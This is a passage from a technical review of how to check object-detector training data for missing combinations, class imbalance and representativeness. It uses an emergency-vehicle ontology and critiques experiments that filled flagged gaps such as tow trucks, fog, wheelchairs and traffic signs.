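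Vonderhaar and colleagues describe the image conditions in this set as similar to those in the full set, which is true of nearly every count. However, one of the 24 counts is zero, which is easy to overlook because the expected zero is in another table. A pass-or-fail rule for each condition would have flagged it.

### Removing impossible combinations

Some of the 34,992 combinations make no sense. The lowest resolution range covers images 32 to 64 pixels wide, and heavy blur smears each point over 15 to 30 pixels, which is between a quarter and nearly all of the image's width. Nobody could recognise a vehicle in such a picture. Excluding the lowest resolution range with any of the four kinds of heavy blur removes only four of the 395 pairs, but 9,360 of the full combinations, more than a quarter.

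*A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) traces constraints in software testing to incompatible hardware, limits on possible configurations and design choices. For a training set, developers can find some constraints in the operational design domain. If a car drives only by day, removing night from the illumination factor eliminates a third of the full combinations. Other constraints follow from definitions. Cody and colleagues describe images of handwritten digits by the digit and by whether it has a closed loop, which only 0, 6, 8 and 9 have in their scheme, so 10 of the 20 possible pairings of digit and loop value cannot occur.

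One way to apply such rules with an ontology is to write them as constraints in the Web Ontology Language. A reasoner can then test each combination by supposing that an image with those values exists. If this contradicts the ontology, developers remove the combination from the list. The open-world assumption caused problems when counting tow trucks, but it is useful here because a combination stays on the list unless the ontology rules it out.

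Alternatively, developers can store the exclusions as triples and have the query skip them. A railway ontology might contain the triple "level crossing, never under, tunnel". This line, added to the earlier query for pairs of classes and conditions, then removes the pair from the results:

```
FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?class :neverUnder ?condition . }
```

Developers should exclude only combinations that are impossible or outside the system's intended use. Asudeh and colleagues give pregnant men as an example of an invalid combination in personal data, but in their experiment they also exclude anyone under 20 who isn't single, although some teenagers are married. Similarly, a rule against pedestrians on motorways would exclude a tow-truck operator who gets out to attach a cable. Rules like these remove rare cases from the list of combinations, and those are the cases most likely to be missing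 from the data.

### Finding the most general gaps

A list of missing combinations can be too long to read even after impossible ones are removed, and much of it is repetitive. For example, a dataset with no tow trucks also has no tow trucks in haze, at night, or in haze at night. Asudeh and colleagues therefore search for the most general gaps, which they call maximal uncovered patterns.

A pattern gives each factor either a value or an X, which stands for any value. A pattern is uncovered if fewer than a chosen number of items match it. An uncovered pattern is maximal if replacing any one of its values with an X produces a pattern with enough matches.

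The ten invented images can serve as an example, with three factors: vehicle category, haze (yes or no) and night (yes or no). Images 5 and 6 count once for each of the two categories they show. There are 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 patterns, including those with an X, and one match is enough. The search goes from general to specific:

1. Check single values. The pattern (tow truck, X, X) has no match, so it is a gap. The search skips the eight more specific patterns that include tow trucks.
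2. Check pairs of the remaining values. The patterns (fire vehicle, haze, X) and (X, haze, night) have no match, although each of their values occurs separately.
3. Check full combinations that don't fall under a gap already found. There are eight, and all of them occur.

The three patterns summarise 15 uncovered ones. The earlier grid paired classes with conditions, so it could not have revealed the lack of hazy nights, which combine two conditions.

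One photograph of a fire engine and a tow truck together on a hazy night would fill all three gaps. More specific gaps would then appear, such as tow trucks by day. Asudeh and colleagues let developers ignore combinations of more than a chosen number of values, and provide an algorithm that looks for the fewest new items needed to fill the other gaps. Finding the minimum is computationally hard, so the algorithm repeatedly picks the item that fills the most remaining gaps.

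The search can also be slow, because the number of maximal patterns can grow exponentially with the number of factors. The team's fastest method for medium-sized gaps moves from general patterns to more specific ones until it finds an uncovered pattern. It then moves back to the most general uncovered version of that pattern and discards every pattern that is more general or more specific than that version. The emergency-vehicle ontology has 430,080 patterns, few enough for a computer to count one by one.

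The team tried the method on the sex, age, race and marital status of 6,889 people in records from COMPAS, a system that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Each individual value had more than ten people, so the data would pass a level 2 check with a minimum of ten. But there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of them pairs. For example, only two people were widowed and Hispanic, and both had reoffended several times. After excluding the combinations they considered invalid, the team needed five new profiles to address the remaining pairs, because one profile, such as a widowed person over 60 of another race, belongs to several pairs.

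Even the shortened list gets long when there are more attributes. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal patterns when the minimum was 50 listings per combination. Most specified five or six values. Only one specified a single value and fewer than 40 specified two, so a developer could reasonably start with those.

*Chameleon* (2024) uses the same patterns to decide what new data a generative model should produce.

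### Comparing two data sets

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a measure that needs no list of permitted combinations. The team included Richard Kuhn and Raghu Kacker of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their measure compares a data set *S*, usually the training data, with a second set *T* from the place of use:

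SDCC<sub>t</sub>(*T*, *S*) = |*T*<sub>t</sub> \ *S*<sub>t</sub>| / |*T*<sub>t</sub>|

Set difference combinatorial coverage is the share of the *t*-way combinations in the test set *T* that are missing from the training data *S*. It is 0 if *S* contains all of them and 1 if it contains none. Every combination in *T* has occurred, so there are no impossible ones to remove. But *T*, like any test set, can have the same gaps as *S*.

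The 2024 slides by Lanus and colleagues describe an application to aerial images of aircraft. A model trained on Southern California images, which covered 88% of the combinations in the Northern California images, did worse on the northern images. A model trained on the northern images, which covered 98% of the combinations in the southern ones, had no such drop in the south. Performance fell where coverage was lower, as expected, but two regions are too few to establish that coverage was the cause.

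Cody and colleagues tested the measure on 60,000 rotated images of handwritten digits, using a network trained only on upright ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and where it falls on a map produced by a second network. An image counted as covered if all six pairs of its values occurred in the upright data. At 30 degrees of rotation, the network classified 76% of the covered images correctly and 51% of the others. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

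Missing combinations were therefore a useful sign of difficulty, but covered images could also be difficult. At 90 degrees, 68% of the images still counted as covered, and the network read only 21% of those correctly. None of the factors recorded the angle directly, and only the position on the map depended much on it. When the team left that factor out, coverage no longer correlated with errors. Similarly, two data sets can match on every factor in the emergency-vehicle ontology but differ in camera height.

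Developers therefore need a way to choose the factors. Lanus and colleagues tested several factors using RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. They withheld values of a factor from the training data and compared the results on test images with and without those values. Withholding values made a statistically significant difference to both precision and recall for biome (the type of natural environment), hour of day and image resolution. For season, it made a significant difference only to recall, and for the satellite's viewing angle, to neither. A developer could use such results to drop a factor, and dropping one with three values cuts the number of full combinations by two-thirds. As with the choice of ranges, however, the evidence comes from a trained model.

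Unless developers set a higher minimum, all these measures treat a combination that occurs once the same as one that occurs a thousand times. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* why this suits conventional software better than machine learning. Many software faults are deterministic, so a single test that includes the faulty combination will reveal them. A model, however, learns from repetition, so one example may have no noticeable effect.

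The team developed ways to measure how often each combination occurs in the training data and how uneven these frequencies are. In a pilot study with several classical learning algorithms on one public data set, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always reduce it.

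## Class balance and representativeness

A data set can contain every class in the ontology and still have 400 police cars for each tow truck. Whether this imbalance is a fault depends on the target distribution, the proportions the data set is meant to have. Three targets are common, and the literature often treats them as one.

### Equal, natural and risk-weighted shares

Suppose a car meets police vehicles, ambulances and tow trucks in the ratio 6:3:1.

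- With equal shares, each class makes up a third of the data.
- With natural shares, the data match the place of use, at 60%, 30% and 10%.
- With risk-weighted shares, developers multiply each natural share by the harm they expect from missing an object of that class, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. If missing an ambulance is twice as harmful as missing a police vehicle, and missing a tow truck is three times as harmful because its operator is often standing in the road, the products are in the ratio 6:6:3. The shares are then 40%, 40% and 20%.

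The harm weights are judgements. Wiesbrock defines risk as severity multiplied by the probability of failure. Before training, nobody knows how often the detector will miss each class, so developers have to use how often the car encounters each class instead.

Researchers in imbalanced learning generally call data balanced when the classes have equal shares. Wiesbrock and Großmann call data balanced when the classes have their natural shares, meaning those found in real street scenes. Vonderhaar and colleagues ask for natural shares of the vehicle categories but settle for equal ones. For image conditions, they leaned towards natural shares. They expected motion blur to be more common than Gaussian blur, and their full set has 36 images with motion blur and 22 with Gaussian blur.

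### Three measures of balance

Let the ontology have *K* classes, let *n*<sub>c</sub> be the number of labels for class *c*, and let *p*<sub>c</sub> be that class's share of all the labels. The imbalance ratio compares the largest class with the smallest:

IR = max *n*<sub>c</sub> / min *n*<sub>c</sub>

It ignores every class in between. Normalised entropy takes them all into account:

H = −(Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> ln *p*<sub>c</sub>) / ln *K*

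This is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when one class has all the labels. An absent class adds nothing to the sum.

Both measures treat equal shares as the ideal. Total variation distance works with any target distribution *q*:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*<sub>c</sub> − *q*<sub>c</sub>|

This distance is the smallest share of labels that would have to change class for the data to match the target. In the three-class example, the distance between the natural shares and equal shares is 0.27, so a data set that exactly matches one of these targets would need 27% of its labels to change class to match the other.

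The table shows the label counts that Vonderhaar and colleagues found in their three data sets and the three measures calculated from those counts, with equal shares as the target.

| Category | Full set | Without tow trucks | Without fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medical services (EMS) | 103 | 123 | 105 |
| Fire | 93 | 111 | 92 |
| Mobile communications | 84 | 98 | 84 |
| Police | 92 | 106 | 91 |
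| Rescue | 84 | 98 | 83 |
| Tow truck | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Total | 540 | 536 | 539 |
| Imbalance ratio | 1.23 | undefined | 1.27 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.998 | 0.896 | 0.998 |
| Total variation distance | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.034 |

The second set has no tow trucks, but its entropy is still about 0.90. A set with 220 police vehicles and 60 of each other class would also score 0.90, although it contains every class. A missing class lowers the entropy less as the number of classes grows. If an ontology has 50 classes and the data contain equal numbers of 49 of them, the entropy is 0.995.

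Software that takes the number of classes from the data instead of the ontology can completely hide the missing class. Dividing by ln 5 instead of ln 6 raises the second set's entropy to 0.998, the same as the full set's. Its imbalance ratio, calculated over the five remaining classes, is only 1.26. Balance measures therefore can't replace a completeness check, and developers should run that check first.

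### How 84 of each became 103

The plan for the full set was 84 images of each category, or 504 in total. The labels add up to 540 because, as Vonderhaar and colleagues explain, some images show more than one emergency vehicle. Their query counts images, not vehicles, so only images that show more than one category raise the total.

The 36 extra labels are 19 EMS vehicles, 9 fire vehicles and 8 police vehicles. The other three categories have exactly 84, as one would expect if the extra vehicles came from photographs of tow trucks and rescue vehicles at accidents.

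Extra vehicles don't explain all the differences, because they can only raise a count. The plan for the set without tow trucks was 101 images of each category except rescue vehicles, which were to have 100, but mobile communications vehicles and rescue vehicles both ended up with 98. One possible cause is that about a dozen of this set's images seem to lack labels.

The full set passed with 103 EMS vehicles instead of the intended 84, so the team must have allowed some tolerance, but they don't state it. They list the uneven counts as a weakness. Replacing the crowded pictures with photographs of single vehicles would have evened out the counts, but a car also has to handle crowded accident scenes.

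### Adding probabilities to an ontology

A plain ontology does not show how often each class occurs in the real world. The statement that a tow truck is an emergency vehicle is true whether a city has one tow truck or a thousand. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Probabilistically Extended Ontologies*, conclude that an ontology may be enough to check whether training data are complete, but lacks the information to prove that they are representative.

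Developers can attach a number to each class, as Vonderhaar and colleagues did, but they have to find that number outside the ontology. Separate shares for tow trucks and for night also don't determine how many tow trucks should appear at night.

Wiesbrock and Großmann propose a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), which gives each cell of the ontology a probability, an estimate of how often such situations occur where the system will be used. Every situation falls into exactly one cell, so the probabilities add up to 1. For example, Wiesbrock puts the chance that a picture of a cat or dog in Germany shows a dog at 3/7. If a third of dogs are black, the cell "black dog" has a probability of 3/7 × 1/3, or 1/7.

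The emergency-vehicle ontology has 34,992 cells even with only one category per image, and nobody has statistics for each of them. The usual way to describe a distribution over so many cells is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of the variables it depends on. If temperature has five ranges and depends on four seasons and four times of day, its table has 16 rows of five probabilities. Developers who split one temperature range in two have to revise all 16 rows, as well as the tables of any variables that depend on temperature.

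Wiesbrock asks developers for much less. They give the marginal distribution of each variable, which is how often each of its values occurs regardless of the other variables, such as how often it snows in a year. They describe the dependencies between variables with logical rules or functions, and an algorithm computes the full network.

A logical rule can be as simple as "it does not snow when it is warm". Suppose it is cold 40% of the time and snows 10% of the time. If the two were independent, there would be snow in warm weather 6% of the time. The rule sets that cell to zero, and the marginals determine the rest:

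| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| No snow | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

For looser dependencies, developers supply a function. Let *F*(*t*) be the temperature they expect at time of day *t*. Many joint distributions have the right marginals for both temperature and time. The algorithm chooses the one that keeps the temperature *T* closest to the curve on average, by minimising

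Σ *p*(*T*, *t*) · |*T* − *F*(*t*)|

This is an optimal transport problem, and standard software can solve it. Real temperatures scatter around any curve, so developers can also add noise, controlled by a parameter β. The algorithm gives each pair of classes a weight of e<sup>−βd²</sup>, where *d* is the number of steps between the class that occurs and the one the function predicts. It then rescales the weights until the marginals are correct again.

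Suppose the sun is low half the time, visibility is poor half the time, and developers expect the two to go together. With β = 1, a low sun and poor visibility occur together 36.6% of the time, and a low sun and good visibility occur together 13.4% of the time. With β = 0, both figures are 25%, so the sun's height and visibility are independent.

Two engineers with the same statistics could therefore estimate the share of situations with a low sun and poor visibility at 37% and 25%, just by choosing different values of β. Wiesbrock suggests checking such parameters against real data, for example with correlation tests. In the main demonstration, a model for automatic trains, many inputs are still placeholders. For example, train and car speeds are uniformly distributed, and cars don't slow down as they approach a level crossing. Writing such assumptions into a PEON lets others question them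 but doesn't make them accurate.

### What a test set needs

PEONs were designed mainly for testing. In Wiesbrock's dogs-and-cats example, two testers measured 94% and 86% for the same model because they used different mixtures of animals. Either could have obtained the figure for Germany by weighting the result for each animal by its share there: 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%.

The weighted result is less precise because the tester has only 100 dogs from which to estimate the accuracy on dogs. Its standard error is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 images in natural proportions. If a test contains no dogs, weighting can't help.

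With a PEON, testers can apply such weights to many cells, or draw test cases with the right probabilities from the start. Wiesbrock and Großmann compared drawing test cases by probability with combinatorial selection, using combinations of two, three and four values. In one experiment, they tested a detector called CenterNet on images from COCO, a large public collection, using a small ontology of people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories. The stricter the combinatorial requirement, the less the test images resembled the training data. They concluded that combinatorial selection will never reproduce the quality figures a developer reports.

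Another experiment used PETA, a collection of pedestrian images labelled with attributes such as age. The developer's accuracy figure for the network was about 0.955. Test sets in which every value in the ontology was equally likely gave a clearly different accuracy. Matching the frequency of each attribute separately brought the result much closer to the developer's figure, and it made little difference whether the frequencies came from PETA or from web statistics and the team's own experience. Including dependencies between attributes brought it closer still. Grube, Massah and colleagues likewise conclude from their experiments in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* (2024) that the statistics of the test data strongly influence the measured performance.

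All the PETA test sets came from the training data, and the reference accuracy applies to PETA's own mixture. The experiment is good evidence that rough frequency estimates can recover a data set's mixture, but it doesn't show that a PEON predicts accuracy on a real street. Combinatorial selection also has a different purpose, exposing failures in rare combinations.

Even for estimating an average, natural shares aren't quite the best choice. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend Neyman allocation, a method from survey research. In its standard form, it makes the number of tests for each class proportional to the class's natural share multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Dogs are harder for the model, so 1,000 tests should include about 551 dogs and 449 cats. (The formula printed in the paper uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, which would give 668 dogs.)

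Test data with the natural mixture of classes is very inefficient for testing rare ones. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than 1% of tow trucks, testers need to show it about 300 tow trucks and have it detect them all. If tow trucks make up 1% of emergency vehicles, a random sample would need about 30,000 emergency vehicles to include that many.

An average can also hide a dangerous difference between groups. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, and the system meets the requirement. In their 2024 paper, Wiesbrock and Großmann proposed equal shares for each skin colour in the test set, which would give the same average and hide the difference. Wiesbrock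 now applies the limit to each group separately and draws the other characteristics, such as weather, from the PEON. Testers can do the same for tow trucks by setting a minimum number of examples for each class, reporting each class's result separately, and using natural shares only to calculate the average.

### Checking training data against a PEON

Wiesbrock also uses the PEON to check training data, in a conformance test:

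1. Draw a random sample from the training set.
2. Assign each item to its cell in the PEON. If that takes too long, merge cells, add up their probabilities, and label the items only with the merged cells.
3. Compare the counts with the expected numbers in a standard statistical test.

One suitable test is chi-squared. For *N* labels and a target share *q*<sub>c</sub> for each class, it calculates

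χ² = Σ (*n*<sub>c</sub> − *Nq*<sub>c</sub>)² / (*Nq*<sub>c</sub>)

For the emergency-vehicle study, with equal shares as the target, this gives 3.2 for the full set and 112 for the set without tow trucks. With six categories, a value above 11.1 would occur by chance only 5% of the time, so the full set passes and the set without tow trucks fails. The calculation treats the labels as independent, which isn't strictly true when one picture shows several vehicles.

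The chi-squared result depends on the size of the data set as well as its proportions. If the full set had ten times as many labels in the same proportions, χ² would be 32 and the set would fail. The test can therefore fail a very large data set over a harmless difference, or miss a serious difference in a small one. A limit on total variation distance is a better pass mark, with chi-squared used to judge whether a difference could be due to chance.

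Conformance to natural shares can also conflict with completeness. If tow trucks make up 0.2% of emergency vehicles, a random sample of 504 vehicles has a 36% chance of containing none. A training set with 84 tow trucks would give a model plenty of examples but would badly fail the conformance test. Wiesbrock argues that training data should meet the same requirements as test data because imbalanced training data distort the system, but the evidence for this is mixed.

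### How much imbalance harms a detector

The number of examples in a class is a poor guide to how well a detector performs on that class. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection*, trained a common detector on Pascal VOC, a standard dataset with fairly balanced classes. The correlation between a class's number of examples and its average precision was −0.171, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 20 classes.

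Two other properties were more informative. Accuracy was lower for classes whose examples varied more, measured by the spread of the network's internal representations of them, and higher for classes whose bounding boxes covered a larger total area. Zhao and colleagues divide the spread by the area and call the result information density, which correlated with accuracy even more strongly. When they adjusted three existing training methods to give more weight to classes with high density, the differences between classes shrank and overall performance improved. Tow trucks range from small pickups to heavy recovery vehicles, so they may need more images than a more uniform-looking category.

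Crasto (2024), in *Class Imbalance in Object Detection*, tested remedies on a deliberately uneven set of about 12,000 images. It has ten classes, from 12,982 people down to 883 sinks. The detector was a small version of YOLOv5, from the same family as the one in the emergency-vehicle study, and the baseline already included "mosaic" images, each stitched together from four others. Crasto compared four additions:

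- Class-aware sampling picks a class at random, and then an image that contains it.
- Repeat-factor sampling shows images with rare classes more often. If a class occurs in a share *f* of the images, its factor is √(*t*/*f*) or 1, whichever is larger. Crasto set *t* to 1, so a class in 4% of the images has a factor of 5. Each image gets the mean factor of the classes it contains.
- Loss weights make mistakes on rare classes count for more during training.
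- Mixup blends two images into one and keeps the labels of both.

The table gives mean average precision and, for the two rarest classes, average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | All classes | Trucks | Sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.0 | 34.0 | 41.7 |
| Class-aware sampling | 31.4 | 32.8 | 38.6 |
| Repeat-factor sampling | 31.1 | 30.1 | 40.9 |
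| Loss weights | 31.2 | 30.7 | 39.6 |
| Mixup | 34.3 | 37.2 | 45.4 |

The three methods that favour rare classes lowered the scores of the two rarest classes. Crasto gives one figure per method, so the overall differences of less than a point could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. Mixup, which adds variety without favouring any class, raised the scores of both classes. Crasto's modified version, which favours rare classes, brought no significant further improvement.

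Balancing classes is difficult partly because objects appear together. Repeating images with traffic lights also repeats the cars in them, just as photographs of tow trucks brought in extra ambulances. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) describes this limitation and a method that addresses it by resampling individual objects as well as images. Crasto notes that the two sampling methods have produced modest gains in detectors that first propose regions and then classify them, so the results may not apply to every design.

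Crasto's baseline figures also support the finding about label counts. Cats, with 1,096 labels, scored 72.8, while chairs, with 2,663, scored 21.6. But every class in that set had at least 883 labels, and neither study tested classes with only 20 examples, where the number probably matters a great deal. Collecting more data could also still help where resampling failed. Repeating the same ten tow trucks fifty times gives the detector nothing new to learn from, whereas 500 new photographs would show other makes, colours and angles.

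### Resampling and calibration

Changing the class proportions in the training data also changes the probabilities that a model outputs. When a model is calibrated, about 10% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 10% are positive. Suppose tow trucks make up 2% of the vehicles on the road but 50% of a training set. The odds are 1:49 on the road and 1:1 in training, so a model that learns the training proportions outputs odds 49 times too high. If a vehicle has a true 10% chance of being a tow truck, or odds of 1:9, the model outputs odds of 49:9, or 84%. A car that hands control to the driver only when the model's confidence is low will fail to hand over control in this case.

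The largest recent test of this effect comes from medicine. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, used ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, in which between 1.85% and 35% of cases had the outcome of interest. They trained several kinds of model on the original data, and again after evening out the two classes in one of three ways: discarding cases from the larger class, duplicating cases from the smaller one, or creating artificial cases with SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. SMOTE places each new example at a random point between an existing one, *x*<sub>i</sub>, and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, *x*<sub>j</sub>:

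*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x*<sub>i</sub> + λ(*x*<sub>j</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>), with λ between 0 and 1

None of the three made the models better at telling the classes apart. The usual measure, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by 0.002 to 0.01. Calibration generally got worse. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), rose by 0.029 to 0.080. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, an earlier study of logistic regression, likewise found no gain. It also found that the corrected models strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer class, and more so the rarer that class was. Andersen and colleagues point out that developers who want to catch more positive cases can often just lower the decision threshold of a well-calibrated model.

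Developers can sometimes correct the probabilities afterwards. In the tow-truck example, they would divide the reported odds by 49, a step called prior-shift correction. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a comparison on five data sets with imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 70, found that this correction works if developers discarded cases from the larger class but not if they used SMOTE. SMOTE changes what the smaller class looks like as well as how common it is, so developers have to recalibrate the model on real data.

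*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 SMOTE-type methods. In the papers that introduced them, the new methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrink when researchers use strong models and tune the decision threshold. Besides the imbalance ratio, the survey lists overlap between classes, mislabelled or borderline examples, and a shortage of examples as sources of difficulty.

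All of this calibration evidence comes from tabular data, mostly with two classes, and a detector that learns many classes from pixels may behave differently. The arithmetic of shifted odds is more general, however, and suggests that it is reasonable to use two datasets. The training set should have enough varied examples of every class, even if tow trucks are then far more common in it than on the road. Developers can then correct the probabilities with separate data in which each class is as common as it is on the road.

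Developers who resample must keep training and test data apart. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of the studies that apply SMOTE resample the whole data set before splitting it. SMOTE's artificial examples in the training data can then be close copies of test examples, which inflates the score, and the test data no longer has the natural class proportions. Andersen and colleagues avoided both problems by resampling only the training data.

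## Whether filling a flagged gap improves the model

A flagged gap is a reason to expect failures, but finding out whether filling it helps requires training a model. Three teams have tested this with ontologies or similar descriptions of a domain, in work on emergency vehicles, wheelchairs and traffic signs. All three report improvements, but weaknesses in the experiments make it hard to tell how much the added data helped.

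### Tow trucks and fog

Vonderhaar and colleagues trained three YOLOv8 detectors, one on each of their 504-image sets. They started from a pretrained network and ran up to 100 passes through the data, stopping early if 50 passes brought no improvement. They then compiled a special test set with 16 tow trucks and 15 hazy images.

| Training set | Tow trucks identified | Hazy images correct | Overall precision | Overall recall |
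|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 of 16 | 10 of 15 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Without tow trucks | 0 of 16 | – | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Without fog | – | 6 of 15 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The team considers both comparisons successful. However, the zero for tow trucks was almost certain because the detector had never seen that label. It would have scored zero even if it had drawn a good box around every tow truck and called it a rescue vehicle. A car might still respond correctly despite that mistake. Counting how often the detector found no vehicle at all would have been more useful.

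The other half of the comparison is more informative because it shows that 84 photographs were enough for the full model to identify nearly all the tow trucks. The test included only 16 tow trucks, so the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 70% to almost 100%. The test is also a poor measure of false alarms, since a detector that called every vehicle a tow truck would have found all 16. False alarms matter here because more than half of the full model's boxes were wrong overall.

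The fog comparison is a better test because both detectors had learned all six categories. The full model got 10 of the 15 images right, and the other detector got six. If fog in the training set made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 27% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as independent. A paired test would be more sensitive because both detectors saw the same images, but its figure would be 12.5% even if the full model got the same six images right plus four others. The team would have needed about 55 hazy images for each detector to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 40% and 67%.

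Training also involves chance, and the team trained each detector only once. The overall scores suggest that chance or some other uncontrolled factor had a large effect. The detector trained without fog had a precision of 0.74, against 0.41 for the full model. Leaving out the 20 hazy images, 4% of the full set, is unlikely to have raised precision that much. The two scores may come from different validation images or confidence thresholds. Whatever caused the difference could easily account for four hazy images too.

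About a dozen images in the set without tow trucks also seem to lack labels. If the team trained on those images, the detector learned to treat the vehicles in them as background, which could have lowered its recall for every category.

Vonderhaar and colleagues attribute the weak fog result to a shortage of hazy images in the full set. They may be right, but that set had passed their check that every condition had enough examples. The queries correctly counted 20 hazy images, but the team had no evidence that 20 was enough.

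### Wheelchairs

Barzamini and colleagues found their gap by mining text about pedestrians, then tested it. They started with a YOLOv5 detector trained on COCO, which has a "person" label but no wheelchair label. They added 608 images of people in wheelchairs to a training set of more than 100,000 images and trained the detector for 20 more passes through the data. They then tested it on 106 new images of people in wheelchairs.

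The team labelled these images in two ways, with either one box around the person and wheelchair together (merged) or a separate box for each (split). With merged boxes, precision rose from 0.153 to 0.764.

Some of this gain probably came from learning the new way of drawing boxes. The original detector had learned to draw a box around the person alone. If that box is 50 by 110 pixels and lies inside a merged box of 100 by 120, their intersection over union is 0.46, so the detection counts as wrong at a threshold of 0.5 even though the detector found the person.

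The split version avoids this problem, but its results in the published table appear to be in the wrong rows. The team also tested the detector on the 106 images combined with 7,077 from COCO, and the results should be close to those on COCO alone. But with split boxes, the table gives the original detector a recall of 0.935 on the combined set and 0.745 on COCO. The COCO images contain 27,518 labelled people, so the other 106 images would have to show about 80,000 more, all detected, to raise recall that far. The row for the 106 images alone has almost the same scores as COCO. The results after retraining follow the same pattern, so the team probably swapped the results of experiments 2 and 4.

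With those rows swapped back, the results on the 106 images are:

| Boxes | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, before | 0.153 | 0.872 | 0.249 |
| Merged, after | 0.764 | 0.943 | 0.934 |
| Split, before | 0.162 | 0.935 | 0.300 |
| Split, after | 0.485 | 0.957 | 0.898 |

Precision rose by 0.61 with merged boxes and by 0.32 with split boxes, so merging may account for about half of the 0.61 gain. It accounts for much less of the gain in average precision, which was 0.69 with merged boxes and 0.60 with split ones.

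Even the split results don't show that the original detector was missing people in wheelchairs. It already found 93.5% of the people labelled in these images. If each image has one labelled person, retraining raised the number found from about 99 to about 101 out of 106. Retraining mainly reduced the number of boxes counted as wrong, and some of those may have been correct. If the labellers marked the person in the wheelchair but not the person pushing it, correctly finding both would count as one false positive. Retraining on images labelled the same way could teach the detector to ignore the person pushing, which would raise its score but make it more dangerous.

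The added images and the test images came from the same two collections, so the detector could also have learned the collections' typical settings and labelling conventions. Adding 608 images of people without wheelchairs from those collections would have shown how much of the gain came from that. The added images did not measurably worsen detection of people in the COCO images, where average precision stayed at 0.63.

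### Traffic signs

In *Dataset Constrution through Ontology-Based Data Requirements Analysis*, Jiang and Wang compared four pairs of training sets for a traffic-sign detector. The two sets in each pair were the same size, but only one met the coverage requirements taken from the ontology.

| Images in each set | mAP, requirements not met | mAP, requirements met | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 321 | 0.775 | 0.802 | 0.027 |
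| 1,316 | 0.872 | 0.902 | 0.030 |
| 1,768 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.002 |
| 3,260 | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.009 |

All four results improved, but only slightly. If the requirements had no effect, four results would move in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The table reports one score per set, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the team retrained the detectors.

Jiang and Wang explain that they chose comparison images that do not satisfy the requirements, although the table describes the comparison sets as random. A random set would normally include some images that do satisfy them, so the gain over random selection would probably be smaller than the reported gain.

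The mixture of images seems to affect performance more than meeting the requirements does. In another comparison, Jiang and Wang combined three groups of images in different proportions, and mAP ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. That range is more than twice the largest gain from meeting the requirements. Choosing images to meet a requirement also changes the mixture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of proportions.

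In the published reviews of *Dataset Construction through Ontology-Based Data Requirements Analysis*, one reviewer also questioned the method's generality, finding it difficult to judge from autonomous driving alone. Another asked for a link to the data set.

### Targeted and random additions

Adding data often improves a detector, whatever the data contains. To show that the flagged gap mattered, developers need to train one detector with added images that fill the gap and another with the same number of random images from the same source, then score both on an independent test set. None of the three experiments did this. Two studies from 2026 come closer, although they find gaps by testing a trained detector instead of querying labels.

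In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in detectors that find vehicles in aerial photographs. They generated 5,453 synthetic images covering nine types of scene, such as forest and desert, and used them to test three kinds of detector. Each kind was tested in three versions, one trained on each of three real data sets. Across the nine combinations, urban and industrial scenes were the most common weaknesses.

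The team then collected about 2,000 real images for each of three weak scene types: urban (Miami), industrial (Los Angeles) and desert (Phoenix). They added the relevant images to each detector's training set and retrained it. Average precision on the synthetic images rose in all nine cases, by 0.9 to 13.4 percentage points.

For one of the original data sets, Panev and colleagues also added the same number of random images from either another aerial collection or COCO. These additions lowered the scores of two of the three detectors on most types of scene. The third detector did better than the other two with random images, but its largest gains still came from the targeted ones.

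This is good evidence that adding unsuitable images can do harm, but weaker evidence for targeting, because the random images came from different sources than the targeted ones. COCO contains ordinary photographs, mostly taken from the ground. A fairer comparison would add images of forests or farmland from the same suppliers as the Miami and Los Angeles images.

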